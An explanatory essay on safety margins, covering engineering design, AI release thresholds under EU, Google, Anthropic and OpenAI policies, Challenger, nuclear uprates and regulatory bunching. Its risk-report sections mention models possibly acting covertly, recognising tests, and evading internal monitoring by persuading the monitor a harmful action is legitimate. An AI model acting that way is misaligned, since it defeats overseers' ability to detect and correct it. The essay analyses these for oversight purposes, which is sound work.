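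An optimizer tends to find the options whose safety the model has overestimated, as it did in Thind and colleagues' experiments. Picking at random from the acceptable options has one advantage over a stricter limit, because it avoids that search for high performance. The random pick may still have passed the cutoff by luck, and it may be worse than another option on the list in both safety and performance. A buyer can at least discard those inferior options before picking.

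### A short procedure

1. Remove the hazard if that is practical. Hansson describes reducing the inherent danger as the recommended first step in safety engineering, and moving the obstacle would be better than any margin.
2. Find out whether the official cutoff already includes a margin, and for which errors. Add only what it leaves out.
3. If there are good data on how loads and capacities vary, choose an acceptable probability of failure and calculate a design margin. Then double the spread and see whether the result is still tolerable. If it isn't, get better data or use the larger spread.
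4. If the data are poor, use a factor for errors that grow with the load or distance, and a fixed amount for errors that stay the same size. Write down what each one covers, so that nobody relies on it twice.
5. Turn the result into a limit that an inspector can check, and pick the best performer that meets it.
6. If more performance would be worth little, set a minimum for it and maximize safety instead, without dropping the cutoff.

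For the vehicle, the fifth step might produce a limit of 21.4 m on the average stopping distance. That corresponds to 14.6 m/s, the speed that keeps overruns at 1% if the standard deviation is 1 m/s².

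## Keeping a margin when deciding whether to release an AI model

Before releasing an AI model, developers test whether it could help cause serious harm, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon. They compare the results with a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which they think a model needs stronger safeguards. They can release a model below the threshold with ordinary safeguards, but if it is above, they have to strengthen the safeguards first or hold the model back.

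The threshold is a cap, like the 40 m limit on the vehicle's stopping distance. A stopping distance is easy to measure, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. This makes it hard to tell how close a model is to the threshold, and even harder to decide how large the margin should be.

### Why models end up near the threshold

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk. A model just below a level is treated the same as one far below it, although the more capable model is usually worth more. Useful and dangerous abilities also overlap, since the same knowledge of biology can help a vaccine researcher or a weapon maker. This conflict between performance and safety pushes the best allowed option to the cutoff.

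Developers can't precisely control a model's abilities, so one model may be far below the threshold and the next well past it. But each generation tends to be more capable than the last, so the gap between the models and the threshold shrinks unless the developer stops or acts early.

Competition makes stopping harder. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer Anthropic, warns that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

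A developer can also make a model appear further below the cutoff than it is by testing it weakly. Models score higher when testers draw out their abilities with good instructions, software tools and plenty of computing time, a process called *elicitation*. Poor elicitation lowers the score without making the model safer. Testing many versions until one passes has a similar effect, because each additional version is another chance to pass by luck.

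### The EU's safety margin

The European Union asks for a margin in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025). Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although signing is not conclusive proof.

Under Measure 4.1, a company can define risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it has to include a safety margin that allows for three problems:

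- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have understated its abilities, for example through poor elicitation.
- The safeguards may fail, because users get around them or somebody switches them off.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to give details of the margin in its report to the EU's AI Office. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold.

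The Code sets no specific margin and only requires it to be appropriate for the risk. A single number would mean little while each company defines its own tiers, but without one, two companies could keep very different margins and both comply. The reporting duty is more useful, because a company that has to explain which errors its margin covers is less likely to rely on the same margin twice.

Companies that use tiers must also estimate when a model of theirs will exceed the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must state their assumptions. A company needs the same kind of forecast to decide how much room to leave for growth.

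### Google's alert thresholds

Google's framework centres on *critical capability levels*, the minimum abilities with which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. *Early-warning evaluations* estimate how close a model is to such a level. Google also sets *alert thresholds*, designed to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level its "safety buffer".

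The right buffer size depends on how often Google tests. If abilities grew steadily and tests were three months apart, the alert would have to be set at least three months' growth below the critical level. In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

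Version 3.1, published in April 2026, keeps the evaluations, the alert thresholds and the buffer. It requires a full assessment before a new model's first external release, with some low-risk exceptions, and another if a later version is capable enough to undermine the original case for safety. Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress speeds up, but its rules for assessing risk don't specify the size of the buffer.

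When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. If Google decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if the original alert was too cautious. But a company that wants to release the model has a motive to judge the risk acceptable, and the framework calls for outside experts only "as needed".

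The new version also adds *tracked capability levels*, which are lower than the critical ones. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), but not cyberattacks or manipulation. Google introduced them for less severe harms that may begin at lower levels of ability. They make Google act earlier, but each one is a new cutoff that needs its own margin, not just a wider buffer below a critical level. Google defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels.

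The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a comparable alarm. It sets "indicator thresholds" for automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may already have reached a dangerous level. Deeper testing can then check the result. This gives some protection against errors in the automated tests, but it doesn't include a margin for the model to improve before the next round of tests.

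### How Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer

Anthropic used to set a numerical buffer, which its first policy, in September 2023, put at 6× in effective compute. Roughly, this meant the tests had to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

An example in the current policy helps to show how long such a buffer would last. In that example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold:

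ln 6/ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years, or about 10 months

If progress were twice as fast, the buffer would last about five months. A developer that tested every six months, which is often enough at the normal rate, could then test too late.

Anthropic dropped the 6× figure in October 2024, explaining that specific methods could become outdated and that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough" for anyone to say precisely how large a buffer should be. It instead required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, with informal estimates of how further progress would change the results.

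The same update lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments, from three months of improvements made after initial training to six, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval left teams too little time for thorough tests. That reason is understandable, but the update stopped specifying a number for the buffer while giving it more growth to cover.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. In such cases, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, which works like a guard band, although nobody has calculated how wide it is.

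The rewrite also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Version 3.4, from July, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, contains no numerical buffer. For automated AI research, Anthropic says only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

Outside reviewers have criticized Anthropic's safety arguments under the new policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the company's February 2026 risk report on automated research. Its original review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026). In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) criticizes AI companies more broadly for not making structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify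 or disprove.

That complaint applies to the loss of the 6× buffer. Anthropic was right not to keep a number it couldn't justify, but outsiders could at least have asked whether the company had kept to it. An informal estimate gives them much less to check.

### What it would take to size the margin

Suppose a developer has a biology test with 100 tasks, and experts agree that a model able to solve 80 of them would be dangerous. The developer could work out the highest acceptable score like this:

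| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Dangerous level | 80 |
| Users elicit more than the testers did | −10 |
| Growth of 2 points a month for six months | −12 |
| Chance error in a 100-task test, for 95% confidence | −8 |
| Highest acceptable score | 50 |

A model that scores 55 fails, even though it seems to be 25 points below the danger level. If growth doubled to 4 points a month, the limit would fall to 38. Real developers lack good figures for most of these steps.

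Developers usually define their thresholds in words. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. No test score corresponds exactly to that description.

Tests can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that METR also failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself. By November, METR was warning that abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

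**How far tests understate ability.** Google acknowledges that others may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities, and concludes that the tests need to be conservative, but it doesn't say how conservative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two related limitations: models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes, and they may recognize tests more often than it believes. A developer can measure how much a score rises with better instructions, but not how much it would rise with a method nobody has tried.

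**Growth before the next test.** Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Forecasts have also been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. In the ninefold example, a 6× buffer would last about seven and a half months at 1.3 times the normal rate, but only about five at twice the rate. A developer that relied on the forecast and tested every six months would have tested after the buffer ran out.

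More frequent testing reduces the need for good forecasts. If the developer in the biology example tested every month, it could allow 2 points for growth instead of 12. The limit would rise to 60, and the model that scored 55 would pass. Frequent testing works only if the developer can still restrict the model after a bad result, which it can't do once people have downloaded a copy. It also helps less if abilities jump suddenly, another possibility that Anthropic lists in its risk report.

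### An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2

One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the company to observe or expect progress at twice the earlier rate, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

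That doesn't show that Anthropic aimed for a figure just under the threshold. Anything that rises gradually from 1 to 3 passes through 1.97, and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the gap was tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's later estimate was about 2, with a range that Mowshowitz gives as roughly 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, the central estimate would have to be about 1.3 for the top to stay below 2.

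In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

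On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, it stated in a filing for investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that these statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

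Anthropic has also revised the definition, in April and again in July 2026. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that steady progress may not lead to further acceleration. But when a company changes a threshold while its models are approaching it, an outsider can't easily tell how much margin is left.

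A wide guard band would probably have few drawbacks here. Crossing the threshold triggers an outside review if Anthropic's risk report is heavily redacted, and it activates promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when the company has a clear lead. If a false alarm mainly leads to an extra review, Anthropic could reasonably act at an estimate of 1.3.

### How far to trust a finding of low risk

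Anthropic also concluded in its August report that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither.

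*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), reports that METR's reviewers agreed the risk was low. They thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. A margin of that kind shrinks whenever the company builds a more capable model.

The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Suppose someone thinks, before reading the report, that there is a 10% chance the risk is high, and that the methods always give the right answer when it is low. If the methods also detect 95% of high risks, a finding of "low" reduces the chance of a high risk to about 0.6%. If they detect only half, the chance is still about 5%.

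One particular concern was the test Anthropic used to judge whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The test left out tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and real incidents later involved such tactics. Examples in the non-public version of the report also made the reviewers think the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested.

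They recommended attacking the monitoring system from end to end to look for ways through. This would give Anthropic evidence about the EU Code's third problem, safeguards that fail. But a system that survives one team's attacks may still fail against a more capable model.

Outsiders may not be able to check METR's conclusions either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who had that evidence, were uncertain how to interpret it.

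### Limits on training compute

Some rules classify a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it instead of by tests of what it can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model needs stricter oversight if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Developers have a reason to stop just below such a cutoff, but there is little public evidence on whether they do. Many keep their training figures secret, and Anthropic shared its figures with METR confidentially. Even a cluster of models just under the cutoff could be the result of similar budgets.

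Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit even if nobody tries to avoid it. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. It would be just as capable but would appear to have a large margin below the limit. A regulator could lower the limit every year, but would then have to oversee more and more developers, because training runs at the limit would keep getting cheaper.

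## Checking that the gap has not been used up

A safety margin can disappear while its stated size stays the same. People may change what counts as a failure, work slightly closer to the limit each month, or adjust a measurement to get past a threshold. They may also use up the margin openly, with a regulator's permission. Most of these changes leave evidence that someone could find before an accident.

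### The O-rings' "safety factor of three"

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, but hot gas had escaped through it. NASA had kept flying the shuttle even though gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how officials justified the flight. On one earlier mission, erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius. Officials concluded that the rings had "a safety factor of three".

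But a factor of safety is relative to the expected load, and the designers expected no erosion. Feynman compares the ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, and Feynman concludes that safety can't be inferred from the ring's erosion either.

NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, but the data it was fitted to scattered widely, with some points showing twice the predicted erosion. If the formula predicted erosion of a third of the ring's radius, the actual erosion could plausibly be two-thirds, which would reduce the supposed safety factor from 3 to 1.5. The strength of the gas stream was also unpredictable, and gas could blow past a ring that had hardly eroded.

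Feynman found a similar change in the rules for turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a certain time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failure. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked blade as a failure. The earliest cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A factor of 2 would therefore have limited the blades to about 690 seconds, but the new limit was 1,375 seconds.

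Even that was too generous, because inspectors had last seen those blades crack-free at 1,100 seconds, and some later tests produced cracks by 1,150. Measured against a crack at 1,150 seconds, the actual factor was about 0.84. The last step was to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

Feynman accepted that the engines might still be safe. Cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, and three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades, and none of the blades had broken off. But that argument requires evidence about how fast cracks grow, and changing the definition of failure doesn't provide it.

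In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the wider process the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers and managers examined each unexpected result, judged it acceptable and then used it as the baseline for the next one. In her account, nobody had to decide to take a large risk, because each decision departed only slightly from the one before.

Past success made those decisions look better supported than they were. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and if the engineers were right, the chance that all those flights would succeed was still 79%. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, but the record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'.

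The sign of this kind of loss is a definition that changes after the results arrive. It is hard to spot because officials could still quote a safety factor of two or three. An auditor should compare the current definitions of failure and expected load with those in the original design documents. AI developers that revise a release threshold as their models approach it need the same check.

### Drift under pressure for output

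*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers a more general model of how organizations move towards an accident. In this model, three boundaries limit how people can work. The company loses too much money beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers push them away from the economic boundary, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from the workload boundary. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but only while the campaigns last.

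Layers of protection make the drift harder to see, because if one layer fails, the others still prevent an accident. Rasmussen argues that people can then weaken a layer without noticing any effect. One person's distance from the boundary also depends on what people in other departments have done to their own layers.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment, lorries were overloaded, and there were too many passengers, all of which made the ferry less stable. Time pressure and a transfer to a different port also affected how the crew docked. People in separate departments made these decisions at different times, and Rasmussen doubts that any of them could have seen how the decisions combined during their daily work.

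The shuttle programme was under cost pressure from the start. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, cost was the main concern of the board that chose the booster's manufacturer, Thiokol. NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design, development and verification.

Accident investigations are biased evidence for this model, because investigators study organizations that had disasters and rarely study those that drifted without a disaster or never drifted. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but it doesn't show how common it is.

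The vehicle that must stop within 40 m shows why counting accidents is a poor way to detect drift. Suppose its braking has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the operator starts at 16 m/s and adds 0.5 m/s after every 20 stops without an overrun:

| Speed | Chance of overrunning on each stop | Chance of 20 stops without an overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m/s | 0.016% | 99.7% |
| 16.5 m/s | 0.07% | 98.6% |
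| 17 m/s | 0.28% | 94.6% |
| 17.5 m/s | 0.95% | 82.6% |
| 18 m/s | 2.9% | 55.9% |

The operator has a 77% chance of reaching 18 m/s without an overrun, although by then the risk on each stop is about 180 times what it was at the start. A log of overruns would probably be empty, but the operator could see the drift in a log of speeds after the first 20 stops.

Rasmussen doubts that a wider margin will fix the problem, because people tend to adapt to it and use it up. He recommends making the boundary visible and letting people practise near it, and suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably. This makes sense for a driver who can see the distance to an obstacle, but it is less convincing for the O-rings, because nobody knew where the boundary was. There, a wide margin is still necessary, and somebody has to monitor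 how much of it is left.

### Spending a margin with permission

Nuclear plants in the United States sometimes openly use part of a safety margin to generate more electricity. A plant's licence limits the heat its reactor may produce, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve any increase in that limit, called a *power uprate*. The NRC had approved 171 uprates by January 2022, which together added about as much capacity as eight new reactors, according to its *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*.

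The smallest uprates, of less than 2%, come from better measurement. Since 1974, plants using the NRC's standard method of analysing a loss-of-coolant accident had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, in case the instruments read too low. A rule published in June 2000, NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*, allowed a smaller allowance for plants that could justify it. In an example from NRC (2007), a plant installs a more accurate meter for the water flowing into its steam generators:

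| | Old meter | New meter |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed power, as a share of the old limit | 100% | 101.5% |
| Allowance for measurement error | 2% | 0.5% |
| Power assumed in the accident analysis | 102% | about 102% |

The accident analysis gives the same result as before, so the calculated slack hasn't changed. But the reactor now usually produces 1.5% more heat. If the new meter is no better than the old one, the true power could reach 103.5%, more than the analysis assumed.

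The NRC gave several reasons for accepting this. Other assumptions in the analysis were much more pessimistic than the 2%. For example, plants had to add 20% to a standard estimate of the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown, and to assume the most damaging single failure of the emergency cooling equipment. Experiments since 1974 suggested that the method overestimated peak fuel temperatures by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit, while a 1% change in power would change the peak by only about 15°F (8°C).

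The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (2000) supported the change on the principle that a margin can shrink when the uncertainty it covers has shrunk. The committee also asked what an uncertainty of "x%" meant. If it meant that 95% of errors were smaller than x%, the guidance needed to state that.

To apply this principle, a regulator has to know which uncertainty the margin was for, and the NRC had trouble finding out. The 1974 rule said that the 2% allowed for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that it covered other things too, but an earlier draft had mentioned only instrumentation error. The NRC searched the records of the original hearings and found no explanation for the change in wording or for the choice of 2%. It concluded that the margin had covered measurement error alone. That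 is a reasonable reading, but the NRC would not have had to infer it if someone had written down in 1974 what the margin covered.

An industry group argued that more accurate meters made plants safer, because the power was less likely to exceed the level in the analysis. The NRC did not fully agree, replying that a plant that used the better meter to raise its power might slightly reduce its overall margin, which could be acceptable if the change was small and controlled.

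The new meters then caused another problem at the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. The plants had installed one model, called Crossflow, in 1999 and used it to correct their older meters and run closer to the existing limit, which didn't require the NRC's review. According to NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), one warning sign at Byron was that the total flow didn't match the sum of the flows in the four separate pipes. Tests in 2003 found that the meters' readings could let the reactors exceed their licensed power. One reactor may have been about 0.6% over, according to an NRC event report.

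Thirty US reactors were using the Crossflow meter by 2004, including 13 that had used it to justify an uprate. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska received permission for an uprate in January 2004 but gave it up that May without having used it, after the supplier warned that the meter might be inaccurate (*Nuclear Engineering International* records both decisions). By June 2007, the meter had led to excess power at six plants, according to the NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007). The NRC suspended its approval for new uses in September 2007, partly because laboratory calibration might not carry over to a real plant.

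The NRC judged the safety significance to be low because the analysis still included its other pessimistic assumptions. This supports its decision to let plants reduce one margin at a time. It also shows that a plant that has reduced a margin because of a new instrument needs to keep checking that instrument.

Some uprates use up more of a safety margin than others. In October 2026, Google and the plant owner Constellation Energy announced a deal to add 890 MW at 11 reactors. *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (World Nuclear News, 2026) attributes the increase to better thermal and electrical efficiency from new equipment. A more efficient turbine can produce more electricity from the same reactor heat, so the change in licensed heat output is the useful figure for checking the margin. The 171 earlier uprates added 24,089 MW of heat to get about 8,030 MW of electricity.

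Demand for uprates is likely to continue. *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026) cites a US government goal of 5 GW from uprates and restarted plants by 2030.

### Steering the measure

If a rule depends on a number that companies control, they can change the number just enough to benefit. Japan's fuel-economy targets drop suddenly at certain car weights, so a manufacturer whose car is slightly below one of these weights can get an easier target by making the car heavier.

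Ito and Sallee (2018) found in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* that cars did become heavier in response. Their data covered ten years and two rule changes, according to E2e's summary in *Working Papers*. Their earlier draft reported that 10% of vehicles were bunched at the weight thresholds. It estimated that the extra weight did $1,500 of harm to other people per affected car, or $700 million a year, which implies about 470,000 cars.

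A histogram shows this kind of bunching. Suppose most 10 kg bands around a threshold contain about 100 cars, but the band just above it contains 160 and the two bands just below it contain 70 each. Without the rule, the counts would probably change smoothly. The 60 extra cars above the threshold match the 60 missing from below it, which suggests that manufacturers moved them across the threshold.

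A peak at one weight could also have another cause, such as a popular design. If a rule change moves the threshold and the peak moves with it, the threshold is probably the cause.

An auditor can draw the same graph for safety tests. Suppose that 40 readings are close to a cutoff, and 34 just pass while six just fail. If each reading were as likely to pass as to fail, the chance of 34 or more passing would be about 4 in a million. Somebody may have retested the failures until they passed, rounded the readings up or left the failures out of the record.

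But choosing the best performer that passes can also produce a peak just inside the cutoff, even when no readings have been selected or altered. To tell these causes apart, the auditor can remeasure a sample of the borderline items with a separate instrument. If the new readings are spread across both sides of the cutoff far more widely than measurement error would explain, the original readings were probably selected or altered.

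A company with a stricter internal limit should draw the histogram over a range that includes both limits. If the company follows its own rule, the peak will be at the internal limit. A growing number of items between the two limits means people are using up the margin, even though everything still passes the official test.

### Why some polluters stay well below their limits

Many factories and sewage plants stay well below the cutoff, discharging much less pollution than their permits allow. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, connect this to the variability of their discharges. A plant that aimed for exactly the permitted level would exceed it in many months. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-compliance*, point to penalties. They found that even plants already below their limits cut their discharges further when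 regulators issued fines.

A simple example shows how the two causes work together. A hypothetical plant has a permit for 100 units of pollution a month, and its discharge averages exactly 100. Each unit it removes from the average costs £1,000 a month. Its monthly discharge is normally distributed, and it pays a penalty for every month above the limit. The cheapest policy depends on the variation and the penalty:

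| Standard deviation | Penalty | Cheapest average discharge | Months over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units | £20,000 | 100 units | 50% |
| 15 units | £100,000 | 79 units | 8% |
| 15 units | £300,000 | 69 units | 2% |
| 5 units | £100,000 | 90 units | 2% |

With a penalty of £20,000, the plant saves money by doing nothing and breaking its permit half the time. At £100,000, it keeps a gap of 21 units without anyone requiring a margin. If better equipment reduces the variation to 5 units, the cheapest gap shrinks to 10 units. The reactors with better meters also reduced their gaps, but unlike the plant, their operators needed permission.

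The example also helps explain why the Japanese cars ended up so close to the thresholds. A manufacturer can control a car's weight precisely, so it has little reason to go far past the threshold, whereas polluters have less precise control over their discharges, and being slightly over the limit can be expensive.

A gap is therefore more likely to last if the person who could use it up is penalized when it runs out. This works for a discharge that regulators measure every month, because a breach is easy to find, but it works badly for rare disasters. A manager who raises a 1-in-100,000 risk to 1 in 1,000 will probably finish the job without an accident, and may get a bonus for the extra output. For such risks, the penalty has to be for using up the margin, because accidents are too rare to show that the margin is gone.

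### When nobody knows the total

Large projects often stack several margins. If five teams each add 10% to the load they pass on, the final design load is 61% above the original estimate, although a margin of about 22% would give similar protection if the errors were independent. The excess becomes a safety problem once people find out about it.

Each team can then argue that its own margin is unnecessary because the others have plenty. The design still has a 46% margin if only one team removes its 10%, but none if all five do so for the same reason. Similarly, at Zeebrugge, several departments each made a change that looked tolerable to that department.

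The NRC faced this issue when it reduced the 2% allowance. The industry group proposed that a plant whose meter error turned out to exceed 2% could make up for it with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the analysis. The NRC refused to let plants apply the method "piecemeal". A plant that wanted credit for those assumptions could instead do a realistic analysis that accounted for all the uncertainties together.

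This is somewhat at odds with the NRC's own use of those assumptions to justify the smaller allowance. But a regulator that uses spare margin once, in a published rule, can keep track of how much it has given up. If every plant could make its own trades, the same spare margin might justify several of them.

Small withdrawals are also more dangerous when little is left. Suppose the vehicle travels at 14.6 m/s, and the standard deviation of its braking is 1 m/s², so it overruns on 1% of its stops. Three teams then each use up 5 m of the 40 m:

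| Change | Distance left for braking | Stops that overrun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 1% |
| A cheaper sensor detects the obstacle later | 35 m | 2.5% |
| New software delays the brakes | 30 m | 7.4% |
| The depot stores equipment in front of the obstacle | 25 m | 23% |

Each team could truthfully report that it had used only 5 m. The first change adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk and the last adds almost 16. A team can't work out the effect of its own change unless it knows about the others, so somebody has to keep a running total.

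### An audit list

1. **Who owns the margin?** One named person should be responsible for the total, including the parts that different teams added. That person's pay should not depend on output.
2. **What is it for?** The record should list the errors the margin covers and explain its size. It should also define failure and the expected load, so that nobody can redefine them after a bad result.
3. **Who may spend it?** The people who benefit from the extra output can propose a change, but somebody else should approve it. The request should state how much margin will remain after all earlier changes.
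4. **What is logged?** The log should record the slack over time, as well as accidents. It should include failed tests, repeated tests, waivers and changes to definitions. The NRC requires plants to report changes and errors that affect their calculated fuel temperatures at least once a year, even when the effect is fairly small.
5. **What triggers a review?** The owner should choose the triggers in advance. Useful ones include any damage the design did not predict, two instruments that disagree, a peak in the readings just inside a cutoff, and slack that falls below a set level.
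6. **Is the reason for spending it still true?** If a new instrument or controller justified a smaller margin, somebody should test it regularly under working conditions. The owner should also have the authority to restore the old margin immediately if it fails, as Byron's operators did when they cut the reactors' power and went back to the older meters.
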